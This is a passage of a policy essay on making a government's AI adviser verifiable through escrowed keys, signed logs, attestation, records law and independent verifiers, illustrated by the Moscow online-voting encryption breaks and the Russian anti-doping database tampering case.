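Two custodians who combine their points learn nothing about the key. For each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through their two points and gives that key, so every key remains equally likely. A real key has 256 bits, so the arithmetic uses a much larger prime than 17, but the method is the same.

Requiring more shares to recover the key makes it harder for custodians to misuse their shares, but more likely that lost shares will make the key unrecoverable. In the table, each custodian has an independent 10% chance of losing its share before the opening date. In the last column, each instead has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse it.

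| Shares needed | Too few shares survive to open the record | Enough custodians collude to open it early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five custodians to open the record is a reasonable compromise if the two dangers are equally likely and equally bad. But anyone who gains control of three custodians can open it, and the other two may never find out.

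A leader already knows what the adviser told him, so he has more reason to block the opening than to hasten it. Under a three-of-five rule, he can block it by seizing or destroying three shares, leaving only two. Under a two-of-five rule, he would have to seize or destroy four. Outsiders who worry mainly about suppression should therefore prefer a lower threshold than a government that worries mainly about leaks.

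The percentages also assume that custodians fail independently, but the leader could seize every share in the country on the same day by decree. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a decree and a 10% chance that he gains control of any given share held abroad. If three of the five custodians are at home, the chance that he can block the opening is 10%. If only two are at home, it falls to just under 3%, because even after a decree he would usually be one share short.

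Escrow does not prove that the encrypted file contains the real advice. A dishonest operator could encrypt an invented conversation or hand out key shares that don't fit together. To guard against this, the protected environment that runs the adviser could encrypt the file and split the key itself, with an attestation that it used the approved program, so that no official ever handled the whole key. The custodians could also open a few randomly chosen low-sensitivity records each year, partly to check that the procedure still works, since an untested escrow might turn out to be useless ten years later.

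### Committing to a date of release

A proposal written for AI companies combines identity hashes, attested test records and escrow. It starts from the problem that outsiders can't confirm that the safety report published with a new model describes the model they are using, or that the company has published the tests in full. Two systems sold under one version name may be different models. Makers of operating systems can already do better by publishing a list of components with a hash for each.

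Under the proposal, the company would include a hash in the name of each version it deploys, and outsiders could check a version by repeating its calculations. The company would run its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which would keep unalterable records of the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. The company would then place the tested model in escrow and commit to conditions for releasing it. For instance, it could promise to release the model once publicly available models surpassed it in every dangerous ability the company tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular outputs to the hidden model.

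Extending this to an AI adviser is an extrapolation, but the test transcripts would give auditors a baseline to compare with later behaviour, and the escrowed copy would preserve the weights needed to run the 30 neutral questions. Ten versions at 140 GB each would fit on one ordinary disk.

The release condition would have to be different, however. Old weights become less dangerous as better models appear, but a record of what a minister asked about a neighbouring country may stay sensitive for decades. A calendar date is also safer than a condition that depends on the leader. "When he leaves office" works in a country with term limits, but in an autocracy it could mean never. The promise to release the record also has to bind someone other than the government, since a government that holds the only key can let the date pass. If the key is split into shares, three custodians can open the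 record on that date without the government's consent.

### Public checks on secret decisions

Waiting ten years does little to help people who want to know now whether officials are following the rules. Two groups of cryptographers have designed ways to check secret government activity without publishing it. Their work concerns surveillance and secret law in the US, not AI advisers.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, consider electronic surveillance orders from US federal courts. The courts often seal these cases so that the target doesn't find out, and gag orders stop technology companies from telling the affected users. One judge had proposed attaching a paper cover sheet to each case, with a few facts the court could release. In their proposed system, judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish cryptographic commitments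 to what they do. Each then gives a zero-knowledge proof that its conduct is consistent with the rest, and the courts can adjust how much the proofs reveal.

The system produces public totals through multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose three ministries want to publish how often their staff put the same question to an adviser more than five times, but no ministry wants to reveal its own number. The numbers are 4, 9 and 2. Each ministry splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part, and sends one to each of the others:

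| Ministry | Number | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | −20 | 11 |
| B | 9 | −5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 17 | −16 |
| Sum | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each ministry adds up the parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums, 9, 5 and 1, add up to the correct total of 15. Real systems again use remainders, so that the size of a part reveals nothing about the number that was split.

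Frankle and colleagues arranged the computation in levels that match the hierarchy of the courts, and report that it runs efficiently for the whole federal judiciary. A cabinet and its ministries would need less computation if the proofs covered records and counts, not the workings of the language model.

Much of the design's strength comes from involving several parties in each order. If the police leave out a surveillance order that the judge and the company have both committed to, the commitments no longer match. An adviser's records could work similarly, with separate commitments from the ministry that asks the question, the office that runs the adviser and the company that supplies the model. But if all three take instructions from the leader, they can all leave out the same question and their commitments will still match.

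*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses the harder case in which the rules are secret too. After the September 11 attacks, journalists and scholars drew attention to a growing body of classified law in all three branches of the US government. The paper proposes a public ledger on which agencies commit both to their records and to the rules those records should obey. Anyone can then check a short proof that the records comply with the rules, without learning the contents of either.

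Nobody can backdate a record in this scheme, and an agency can't delete one without being accountable for it. The contents stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power, which an ordinary hash commitment doesn't guarantee. This is useful for records that must stay secret for decades. In a variant of the scheme, an agency has to pay a fee if its records show a violation, though the public still can't see the records.

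A government could use such a scheme to prove that every question to its adviser complied with a classified rule, such as a ban on asking about named journalists. Like the proofs that Kroll and colleagues propose, this proof would not show that the rule itself was decent.

### When an AI conversation is a public record

Existing law requires less than these designs would provide. The US has unusually detailed rules on government records, but they do not cover every run of an AI system.

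The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it to make a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. Even then, the agency can destroy "transitory" records when it no longer needs them and "intermediary" records once it has created the next version.

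According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (August 2026), the guidance requires agencies to keep models and code written for them, and prompts that staff circulate or use for official purposes. They need not keep commercial software without significant modifications, or results that employees did not use. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what it must keep.

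The aide who asked 22 times would probably have to keep the favourable answer, because the cabinet relied on it. The other 21 look like unused results, which the guidance lets him discard. An agency could argue in good faith that it had kept everything the law required, and nobody could discover how the aide got the answer. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight.

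Outsiders also need a right to see what an agency has kept. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* reports that no federal appeals court has ruled on whether the Freedom of Information Act covers chatbot conversations. The usual test is whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it. Conversations are most likely to qualify if the agency manages and logs the system, and least likely if only the AI company holds them. An appeals court has already held that browser histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies did not use them and employees could delete them freely. If courts treat chatbot conversations the same way, an agency that wants secrecy has a reason not to log them properly.

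States differ on whether the public can see officials' conversations with AI. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) describes a request for ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. The governor's office refused, calling the logs working papers and internal deliberations, and the state's open records agency largely agreed. In Washington State, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. Many of the documents those officials produced with AI lacked the label that state guidelines require, which is a good reason to record use automatically instead of asking officials to declare it.

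The rules are weakest for the leader himself. A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the White House. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the act was unconstitutional, and the White House counsel issued looser guidance to replace it. *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that in May a federal judge put the change on hold and ordered White House staff to preserve their official records, but declined to restrict the president or the vice president directly.

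Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that Congress adopt a much broader rule, requiring comprehensive logging of the government's use of AI and designating the logs as federal records. The rule would cover the 21 discarded answers. Forethought also recommends systems that automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to a special court or a congressional committee, and better protection for whistleblowers in national security work. It acknowledges that legislatures often lack access to these areas and the capacity to oversee them. The executive would still hold the logs, so the rule would be stronger if a copy went into escrow.

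### The company's copy

When a government rents its adviser from a company, the company could in principle be one of the outside custodians. However, Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company does not store the questions and answers. This is a sensible protection against spies and careless employees, but it means there may be no other copy if the government deletes its own.

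Courts can sometimes force a company to keep data. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. A higher judge upheld the order over OpenAI's objection that it would have to keep billions of conversations. It is much less certain that a court would order the same for a government's secret questions, and someone would first have to know that the records existed.

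The General Services Administration has written its own rules for AI suppliers in contract clause 552.239-7001. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have provided much of what an output record needs. It would have required suppliers to give the government tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data. The system would also have had to disclose which model handled a request and why, and which sources it used, with links and relevant excerpts.

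After two rounds of comments, the GSA issued a narrower version on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and formal rulemaking will follow. Where a system reasons in steps or retrieves documents, the supplier must now make available a summary of the steps the system records, including in an audit trail for administrators. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final definition of data outputs excludes metadata and logs, so the clause protects less material as government data.

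The clause is more useful for detecting changes by the supplier. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that they must also disclose, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. These notices go to the government, so they would help a leader whose supplier had altered the adviser without his knowledge, but the public would not learn from them about a change the leader had ordered.

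When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including retrained weights, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This could destroy evidence, because an auditor would need those files to repeat an old answer. Legal 500 advises suppliers to settle any conflict between deletion and record-keeping duties in advance. To keep its adviser checkable, a government could have the contracting officer order the files transferred to escrow before deletion. The clause also requires suppliers to support the export of government data in standard formats, which would make the transfer easier.

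### Questions that move to unrecorded channels

Recording everything may lead officials to ask their most sensitive questions elsewhere. Ministers can consult a commercial chatbot on their phones, and a leader can use his own unlogged model. The log would then contain mostly routine questions, and outsiders might mistake it for a complete account.

Some evidence supports this worry. Polantz and Sneed report that the White House's replacement guidance appeared to omit disappearing messages, such as Signal's. On 28 October 2026, two senior House Democrats wrote to Trump after TIME reported that he had consulted Grok at a meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, he had asked how Venezuelans might respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, and the following month he ordered an operation to capture him.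 The lawmakers argue that the prompts and answers are presidential records. They also asked whether the White House keeps any record of conversations on commercial platforms. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* adds that, according to the reports the letter cites, he "spent hours" talking to the chatbot. If those conversations took place on someone else's account, even a complete log of the government's own systems would not include them.

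Recording can also do harm when everyone is honest. A minister who expects to see her questions in a newspaper may not ask the adviser whether her own policy has failed, although that is when she most needs advice. Pennsylvania's exemption for working papers protects this candour but also hides misconduct. Escrow with a long delay is a better compromise, because a minister is likely to worry less about a historian reading her questions in 15 years than about a reporter reading them next month.

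A government can also make the recorded adviser more attractive than a private chatbot, for example by letting only the official system search classified reports. An official who used a private chatbot would then have to do without the reports or copy them out, which is itself a risk. This would keep most civil servants on the recorded system, but it would do less to restrain a leader, who can order someone to load the same reports onto a private machine.

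The cabinet could also adopt a rule that nobody may cite an AI system's advice without giving the number of its output record. A leader could still consult a private chatbot and let it persuade him. But he would find it harder to tell his ministers that the government's adviser supported a plan, because any minister willing to challenge him could ask for the number.

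## Who could verify the records in an autocracy

A minister who asks for the number of an output record needs a log to look it up in, and in an autocracy the leader may control every copy of the log. The records can restrain the leader only if a verifier, either a person or a body, compares them with a trusted reference and can report a mismatch.

### Four conditions

A verifier has to meet four conditions, which follow from the weaknesses of the published designs. Applying these conditions to particular bodies is an extrapolation.

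The verifier needs a copy of the log that the leader can't replace. A saved tree head would reveal that an entry had been rewritten, but only a full copy shows the original entry. The verifier also has to keep the copy up to date. If the operator stops sending tree heads in March, the verifier can't check April's records and can only report that the tree heads stopped.

The log may show that the system prompt changed on 3 May, but not which prompt produced better advice. To judge that, the verifier needs a reference configuration that people it trusts have examined. It also needs evidence, such as an attestation, that the live system matches the manifest.

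Lack of skill is less of an obstacle, at least for the simplest checks. A person with a laptop can learn to compare two hashes in ten minutes. Judging whether a mismatch matters is harder because it requires access to both prompts and repeated tests of both configurations.

Finally, whoever finds a mismatch must be able to report it safely to someone with a reason to listen. An official who would go to prison for reporting a mismatch will probably decide it was a software fault.

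A verifier that meets only three of the four conditions is of little use, but several people or institutions can meet all four together. An official might smuggle out the approved prompt, an archive abroad might hold the log, a university might compare the two, and a newspaper might publish the result. This arrangement fails if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing its part, the arrangement works only 41% of the time. With two independent candidates for each role, the figure rises to 85%.

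### Seven candidates

**The leader's own office** can meet all four conditions when a subordinate is the culprit. Suppose the leader's chief of staff keeps the approved manifest on a laptop in a safe. Every morning she sends the adviser's machine a new random number, receives an attestation, and compares it with the manifest. On Tuesday they differ, although nobody has authorised a change. She traces the difference to a technician who added a line favouring the energy ministry's forecasts. She can report this safely because her employer wants to know. (She might be the tamperer herself, so a cautious leader would give a second aide another copy.)

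Now suppose the leader told the technician to add the line. The check still reveals the difference that morning, but it no longer restrains anyone, because the leader can order her to put a new manifest in the safe and she has nobody else to tell.

**The security service** has skilled staff and would be good at catching tampering by a foreign intelligence agency or a dishonest vendor. But it might also tamper with the adviser, because exaggerated threats could help it get a bigger budget. The leader therefore shouldn't let it hold the only copy of the log. If the leader ordered the tampering, the head of the service could hardly report it and expect to keep the job.

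**A state auditor or court** may have the legal power to demand the prompt and can hire experts to study it. This could work well against a ministry if the leader wants that ministry investigated. But an auditor the leader can dismiss will make little progress investigating the leader's own office, and the leader may classify the files.

**Senior party figures** sometimes have power of their own, and they have a motive to check the adviser because they receive its answers too. Their main problem is coordination. If ten of them are each willing to protest only when at least three others join in, all ten may stay silent after discovering a mismatch privately. But if the log sends all ten the same alert at the same moment, each knows that the others have seen it. Such alerts may be the best chance of an internal check on the leader, so he might treat the people who receive them as conspirators.

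**The vendor** knows the hash of the model it supplied and has the skill to investigate a mismatch. A foreign vendor is beyond the reach of the leader's police, though its local employees may not be. But if the government runs the model on its own machines, the vendor may never see the system prompt. If the vendor runs the model, it could be the one who changed the configuration. The vendor could also lose its contract if it complains.

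**A foreign or international body** is usually safe and can employ good engineers. If the operator publishes the log, the body can keep a copy. Getting the reference is much harder because the government may regard the body's staff as spies.

**Exiles and the public** can collect tree heads and keep them abroad. They can compare hashes as well as anyone, and if they pool what they receive, they may catch a split view. Ordinary citizens can secure records before a state withholds them, as the Venezuelan opposition did with printed tally sheets. But if the log contains only commitments, the public will learn that the prompt has changed but not how. People who still live in the country, or whose families do, may be afraid to report even that.

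The ratings in the four middle columns below assume that the leader ordered the change.

| Candidate | Copy he can't replace | Trusted reference | Skill | Safe to report | If a subordinate made the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | No | Yes, until he replaces it | Yes | No | Strong check |
| Security service | No | Yes, until he replaces it | Yes | No | Strong, unless it is the culprit |
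| State auditor or court | No | If he grants access | Can hire it | No | Useful with his backing |
| Senior party figures | If they keep one abroad | If they approved the baseline | Can hire it | Only in numbers | Useful |
| Vendor | If it is foreign | For the model, rarely for the prompt | Yes | Partly | Useful, unless it is the culprit |
| Foreign or international body | If the log is public | If the government cooperates | Yes | Yes | Useful if invited |
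| Exiles and the public | Abroad, if the log is public | Rarely | Some | Abroad, mostly | Limited |

No candidate meets all four conditions against the leader without help. He can most easily silence the bodies with the best access to the reference, and the people he can't silence usually have to wait for a leak.

### Moscow's online votes

Online elections pose a similar problem, since the authority that counts the votes also runs the system that records them. In September 2019, some Moscow voters could vote online for members of the city parliament. The city had posted part of the system's source code and held a public test in July. According to *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (2019), the system used ElGamal encryption and an Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is an append-only log copied across several computers. The copies protect outsiders only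 if people independent of the authority run some of those computers.

Gaudry and Golovnev (2019), in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System*, describe two successful attacks on the encryption. In ElGamal, the public key h comes from a private key x:

h = gˣ mod p

Here p is a prime number, g is a public starting number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. To encrypt a vote m, the voter's device picks a random number r and sends gʳ and m × hʳ, both mod p. Someone who knows x can remove the mask hʳ and read the vote.

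The security depends on how hard it is to find x from h. If p is 23, g is 5 and h is 8, anyone can find that x is 6 by trying one exponent after another. If p is large enough, no known method on an ordinary computer would finish in a useful time. Moscow's numbers were far bigger than 23 but still too small, and Gaudry and Golovnev could recover the private keys within minutes using easily available resources.

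The developers fixed this, but in the new version each encrypted vote leaked one bit of information about its contents. ElGamal can leak a bit in this way if it fails to hide whether m is a square. With p = 23, the number 3 counts as a square because 7 × 7 = 49 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, but no number multiplied by itself leaves 5. If every mask is a square, multiplying by the mask doesn't change whether a number is a square. So if 3 stands for one candidate and 5 for her only rival, anyone who sees the encrypted votes can count each candidate's votes without the key. With more candidates, the bit only sorts the votes into two groups, which gives an exact count for a candidate who is alone in a group.

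The note on this second flaw is dated 27 August, twelve days before the election. The developers fixed this flaw too. This favours publishing code, even for a government with little interest in being checked. The analysts had the necessary skill and worked at French and American institutions, where the city could do little to them.

Their findings concern the secrecy of votes, and neither attack shows that anyone altered a result. In their note, the analysts called the system "poorly documented" and said that they knew its design from the code and some brief descriptions. They also wrote that Gaudry had complained of being unable to test the system properly. Even a complete review of the code could not have shown them whether the city's servers ran the same code on election day. Similarly, an auditor who had an adviser's published prompt but no attestation could not tell whether the adviser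 was actually running with that prompt.

Moscow held more online votes in 2020 and 2021. The 2019 attacks are not evidence about whether officials counted those votes honestly or how much of the later record outsiders could check.

A separate federal online voting system, developed by the company Rostelecom and used in Moscow Region, which surrounds the city, shows how little an official record can contain. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024), a paper in Russian, reports that this system publishes the final totals and the times at which it issued and received each ballot. Observers can't see the marks on the ballots. The paper's method needs more than times, so it includes only a graph of voting activity for the online vote.

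Ballot arrival times might reveal a suspicious burst at three in the morning. But if an official later moved 1,000 votes from one candidate to another, the number of ballots and their arrival times would stay the same. Similarly, if a government published only the dates of updates to its AI adviser, outsiders could check them against changes in the adviser's answers but could not tell a security fix from a new instruction.

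### The Moscow laboratory's database

A better-documented Russian case shows what outsiders can do when they have an earlier copy of the records. Moscow's anti-doping laboratory kept the results of athletes' drug tests in a database. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) examined the evidence in detail, and its award, CAS (2020), describes the manipulation of the database and the work that exposed it.

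Richard McLaren, a law professor who investigated Russian doping for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), reported in 2016 that Moscow's anti-doping laboratory had protected athletes who doped. When a first screening suggested a banned drug, an intermediary found out whose sample it was, and a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped the analysis, reported the sample as clean, and falsified the entry in its own database. McLaren concluded that the sports ministry had directed the manipulation with active help from the FSB, the federal security service. By his account, two of the state bodies that could have checked the database had helped to falsify it.

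WADA wanted the original data so that it could prosecute athletes. According to a legal note by WADA (2021), Russian authorities refused for years to hand it over, saying that investigators had sealed it as evidence in a criminal case. In October 2017, a whistle-blower gave WADA an extract of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. The International Paralympic Committee's *WADA meets with International Federations* reports that WADA's investigators reconstructed this copy and concluded that it was authentic. It contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up.

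WADA suspended Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in 2015 and reinstated it in September 2018 on condition that WADA receive an authentic copy of the laboratory's data by the end of the year. A WADA team copied over 23 terabytes at the laboratory in January 2019, after the deadline. WADA now had two versions of the database, one of which had been outside Russian control for more than a year.

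#### What had happened to the data

CAS found that on 17 December 2018 somebody set the clock on the laboratory's main system back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups, and overwrote the empty disk space with zeros so that nobody could recover what had been there. The same person or others then deleted the records of these commands.

On 8 January, somebody turned the clock back again and installed an older version of the database, so that it appeared to have been there since May 2015. They then tried to return the clock to 8 January 2019 but mixed up the day and the month and set it to 1 August. On 16 January, while WADA's team was still making its copies, somebody backdated a second server and wiped its free space too.

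The laboratory's system administrator admitted in a written statement that he had changed the clock and deleted files and log entries, but called this maintenance. Russian experts said he had deleted the backups to free up space, although the disk was about 93% empty. RUSADA said he was too ill to testify, and CAS gave his statement very little weight.

A witnessed log would make such backdating much harder. An administrator can enter any date on a computer, but the tree head that outside witnesses signed in June 2015 would not cover a false May 2015 entry added after the signing.

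The most revealing changes were in messages between laboratory employees. Russian experts themselves drew WADA's attention to these messages in August 2019. The messages seemed to support the theory that the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had exposed the doping scheme, had really been extorting money from athletes. WADA's experts compared the messages in the two copies:

- three had different contents
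- ten appeared only in the copy from 2019
- 25 appeared only in the whistle-blower's copy

In the whistle-blower's copy, an employee tells a colleague in a July 2013 message, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". The 2019 copy has a long message in its place, from a different sender to a different recipient, about making samples look dirty so that athletes would pay. Some of the deleted messages tied another employee, whom Russia's side had used as a witness, to the manipulation of samples.

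#### Whether anyone had to trust the whistle-blower

RUSADA objected that the earlier copy was unreliable. WADA had withheld some of its files because they might have identified a confidential witness, and CAS twice refused to order their release. RUSADA's expert argued that without those files nobody could establish that the copy was genuine. Any secret source poses this difficulty, because the details that would prove where a copy came from may also reveal who took it.

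CAS avoided most of the difficulty because the tampering had left other traces. WADA's experts recovered fragments of deleted files from the disks copied in 2019, including the original wording of the three altered messages. The altered messages were also numbered out of order. Where the new text was too long for the original space, the database had stored it in two pieces, which it had done with no other message.

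These traces proved the three alterations without the whistle-blower's copy. CAS then used that copy to confirm the ten insertions and 25 deletions. The copy had existed since at least October 2017, and its messages matched fragments on the Russian disks. When a lawyer asked RUSADA's expert for any explanation, even a theoretical one, other than the copy being authentic, the expert had none that the panel could accept.

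The earlier copy therefore mattered more for detecting the changes than for proving them. RFE/RL (2019) reports that WADA opened its case after finding discrepancies with that copy. If the tampering had been more careful, the copy might have been the only evidence, and the dispute over its origin could have decided the case.

Cryptography could have helped in two ways. If WADA had published a hash of the copy in October 2017, it could have shown later that nobody had edited the file since, although the whistle-blower might still have edited it earlier. If the laboratory had routinely signed tree heads covering its entries, its own signature would have authenticated any copy that matched an old tree head, and WADA would not have needed to trust the whistle-blower or reveal anything about him or her. Manifests leaked from an AI adviser's signed log could likewise be authenticated without trusting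 the official who leaked them or revealing anything about that person.

The case also shows how outsiders can meet the four conditions between them. The whistle-blower supplied the copy, and WADA kept it abroad and used it as the reference. Forensic experts at the University of Lausanne provided much of the skill, and a Swiss court could consider the findings without fear of the Russian government.

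CAS found that the changes were made while the Russian laboratory was under the control of the Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers directly to the president. RUSADA was responsible for fighting doping, but RUSADA (2021) says that it never had access to the laboratory's data. Its director general wrote in September 2019 that "we were betrayed" and accepted that the rules required a finding against his own agency. He was evidently willing to speak, but he could not have discovered the changes himself without a copy of the data.

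#### The sanctions that survived

WADA's executive committee decided on a four-year package of sanctions in December 2019. RUSADA disputed it, which sent the case to CAS. In December 2020 CAS upheld the finding against RUSADA but reduced the sanctions, as WADA's legal note sets out:

| Sanction WADA sought | What CAS decided |
|---|---|
| Four years | Two years |
| No Russian flag or anthem at major events | Upheld for the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships, though uniforms could show the national colours, and "Russia" beside "Neutral Athlete" |
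| No hosting of major events, or bidding for them | Upheld for the same events, without the extra ban on bidding for the 2032 Games |
| Government officials barred from major events and from the boards of sports bodies | Upheld for the same events, with exceptions for some board members |
| Senior Olympic and Paralympic committee officials barred from major events | Rejected |
| Athletes must prove that the scheme did not involve them | Rejected |
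| A fine of up to $100,000 | Upheld |

RUSADA also had to reimburse WADA $1.27 million for its investigation. It had argued that it couldn't be liable for what others did to data it didn't control. CAS replied that accepting this excuse would let unscrupulous governments undermine the system without consequences. In January 2021 RUSADA said it strongly disagreed with the findings but would not challenge the award.

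The sanctions did not bring back the missing data. The whistle-blower's copy had raised suspicions about many athletes, but WADA needed the laboratory's full records to confirm or dismiss them. Inside the Games reports that, according to WADA's investigators, the tampering could hamper the cases of up to 145 of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. Outsiders who kept only hashes of an adviser's log would likewise be unable to recover missing records.

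WADA could also demand the database because RUSADA wanted to return to good standing under a code it had accepted. A verifier of an AI adviser would probably lack that kind of access. No international body has a comparable code for government AI advisers, and an autocrat would have little reason to sign one that let foreigners read his adviser's prompt.

### A legislature that can refuse

A democracy can assign the verifier's job to a body that the leader doesn't control. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring the US Congress to approve certain government AI systems before the executive may use them. O'Keefe bases this on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, and argues that an AI system able to do the work of a whole department deserves at least as much scrutiny as the person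 who runs that department.

Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse and ban AI use in them by default. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments as candidates. Narrow AI systems could be exempt, and agencies could still develop and test prototypes. To use a system outside these exceptions, the president would send Congress a detailed description of the system, its safeguards, its authorised users, its test results and the changes officials may later make to it. Congress would negotiate over the proposal and vote on it as an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face civil and criminal penalties, as could vendors who knowingly helped them.

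The approved description of an AI adviser would serve as the trusted reference. Its list of permitted changes would be especially useful, because it would distinguish a routine security fix from a new instruction before anyone had a motive to confuse the two. O'Keefe doesn't propose a manifest, but if the law included the hash of one, Congress could check whether the executive was still using the system Congress had approved. Advising on fuel subsidies would probably fall outside the suggested functions, so Congress would have to add it.

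O'Keefe also wants a congressional office with its own AI experts and secure computers for examining classified systems. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff in it, and the law would protect the minority's share. That protection may be the proposal's most valuable feature, because a president whose party controls Congress would still face experts who work for the opposing party.

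O'Keefe accepts as reasonable the concerns that Congress is gridlocked, unpopular and poorly equipped to judge technical questions, but thinks that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. That reply is fairly persuasive where the legislature has some independence. In a country whose parliament approves whatever the leader sends it, the same procedure would give a retuned adviser the force of law, and there would be no minority party, and so no minority staff.

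O'Keefe also warns Congress against depending on the executive's own experts, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that CAISSI's ties to the White House had become closer. Two anonymous former government officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics worried that the administration might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence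 and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The White House didn't respond to the agency's specific questions about the centre. An earlier CNA article from October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, gives the account some support, though it also relies on unnamed officials. It cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

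Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding. The Commerce Department was already part of the executive, so the centre was never as independent of the president as a congressional office would be. But the reported arrangement would bring the testers closer to people with an interest in the results, while outsiders can't see those results.

A cryptographic commitment could partly make up for this. If the testers published one for each report as soon as they finished writing, and gave Congress the means to open these commitments, Congress could later check whether the released version matched the original. That would expose an edited report, but it would do nothing about a test the White House had asked the testers not to run.

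## Whether detection deters a leader

Someone may find a mismatch in the adviser's records and manage to report it. If the leader ordered the change that caused the mismatch, he probably considered that possibility beforehand and went ahead anyway. Better records would have stopped him only if he expected bad consequences from being caught.

### The condition for deterrence

A leader who weighs gains against losses will leave the adviser alone if

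b < p·q·L

Here b is the leader's gain from retuning the adviser, and p is the chance that someone detects the change. If someone does, q is the chance that someone able to penalize him does so, and L is the loss he then suffers. The table gives the expected loss, p·q·L, when L is 100. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Weak detection (p = 0.3) | Certain detection (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment unlikely (q = 0.05) | 1.5 | 5 |
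| Punishment more likely (q = 0.2) | 6 | 20 |

Suppose the leader gains 10 from retuning. If q is 0.05, moving from weak to certain detection raises his expected loss from 1.5 to 5, and he retunes the adviser either way. If q is 0.2, the same improvement raises the expected loss from 6 to 20 and deters him. Even certain detection deters him only if q exceeds 0.1.

Hashes, logs and attestation mainly raise the chance that tampering is detected. They worked well against Symantec because browser makers could reject its certificates, which made punishment likely once misconduct was detected. A subordinate who alters the adviser behind the leader's back is also likely to be punished if caught, since the leader will want to punish him. If the leader ordered the change, the people who could punish the leader may be few, frightened or on his side.

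The condition assumes that nobody punishes a leader who has left the adviser alone, which is optimistic. Critics may blame him whenever the adviser gives an odd answer, as they did with America.gov. If s is the chance that he suffers the loss L without having changed anything, retuning adds only

(p·q − s)·L

to his expected loss. With certain detection, q = 0.2 and s = 0.15, that is 5, so he might as well retune. If matching hashes let him refute false accusations and s falls to zero, it is 20. Reliable records can therefore deter a leader partly by protecting him when he behaves well.

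### Evidence as a deterrent

Kroll, in *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, argues that logs built from commitments and zero-knowledge proofs give a system's designers "a strong incentive" to respect the right values, because deviations become "apparent and undeniable". Making deviations apparent raises p, and making them undeniable may also raise q, because the leader's supporters can no longer excuse their inaction by saying that the evidence is unclear. But Kroll is writing about designers, who usually have an employer, customers and courts to worry about, whereas an autocrat may not.

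Forethought makes the related claim that seizures of power typically require secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. The argument is weaker for retuning an AI adviser, which threatens fewer people. A finance minister might risk his career to stop a coup but not to restore a sentence about fuel subsidies.

Forethought also mentions the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on television, so there was nothing to detect, and it was the refusal of people he depended on that mattered.

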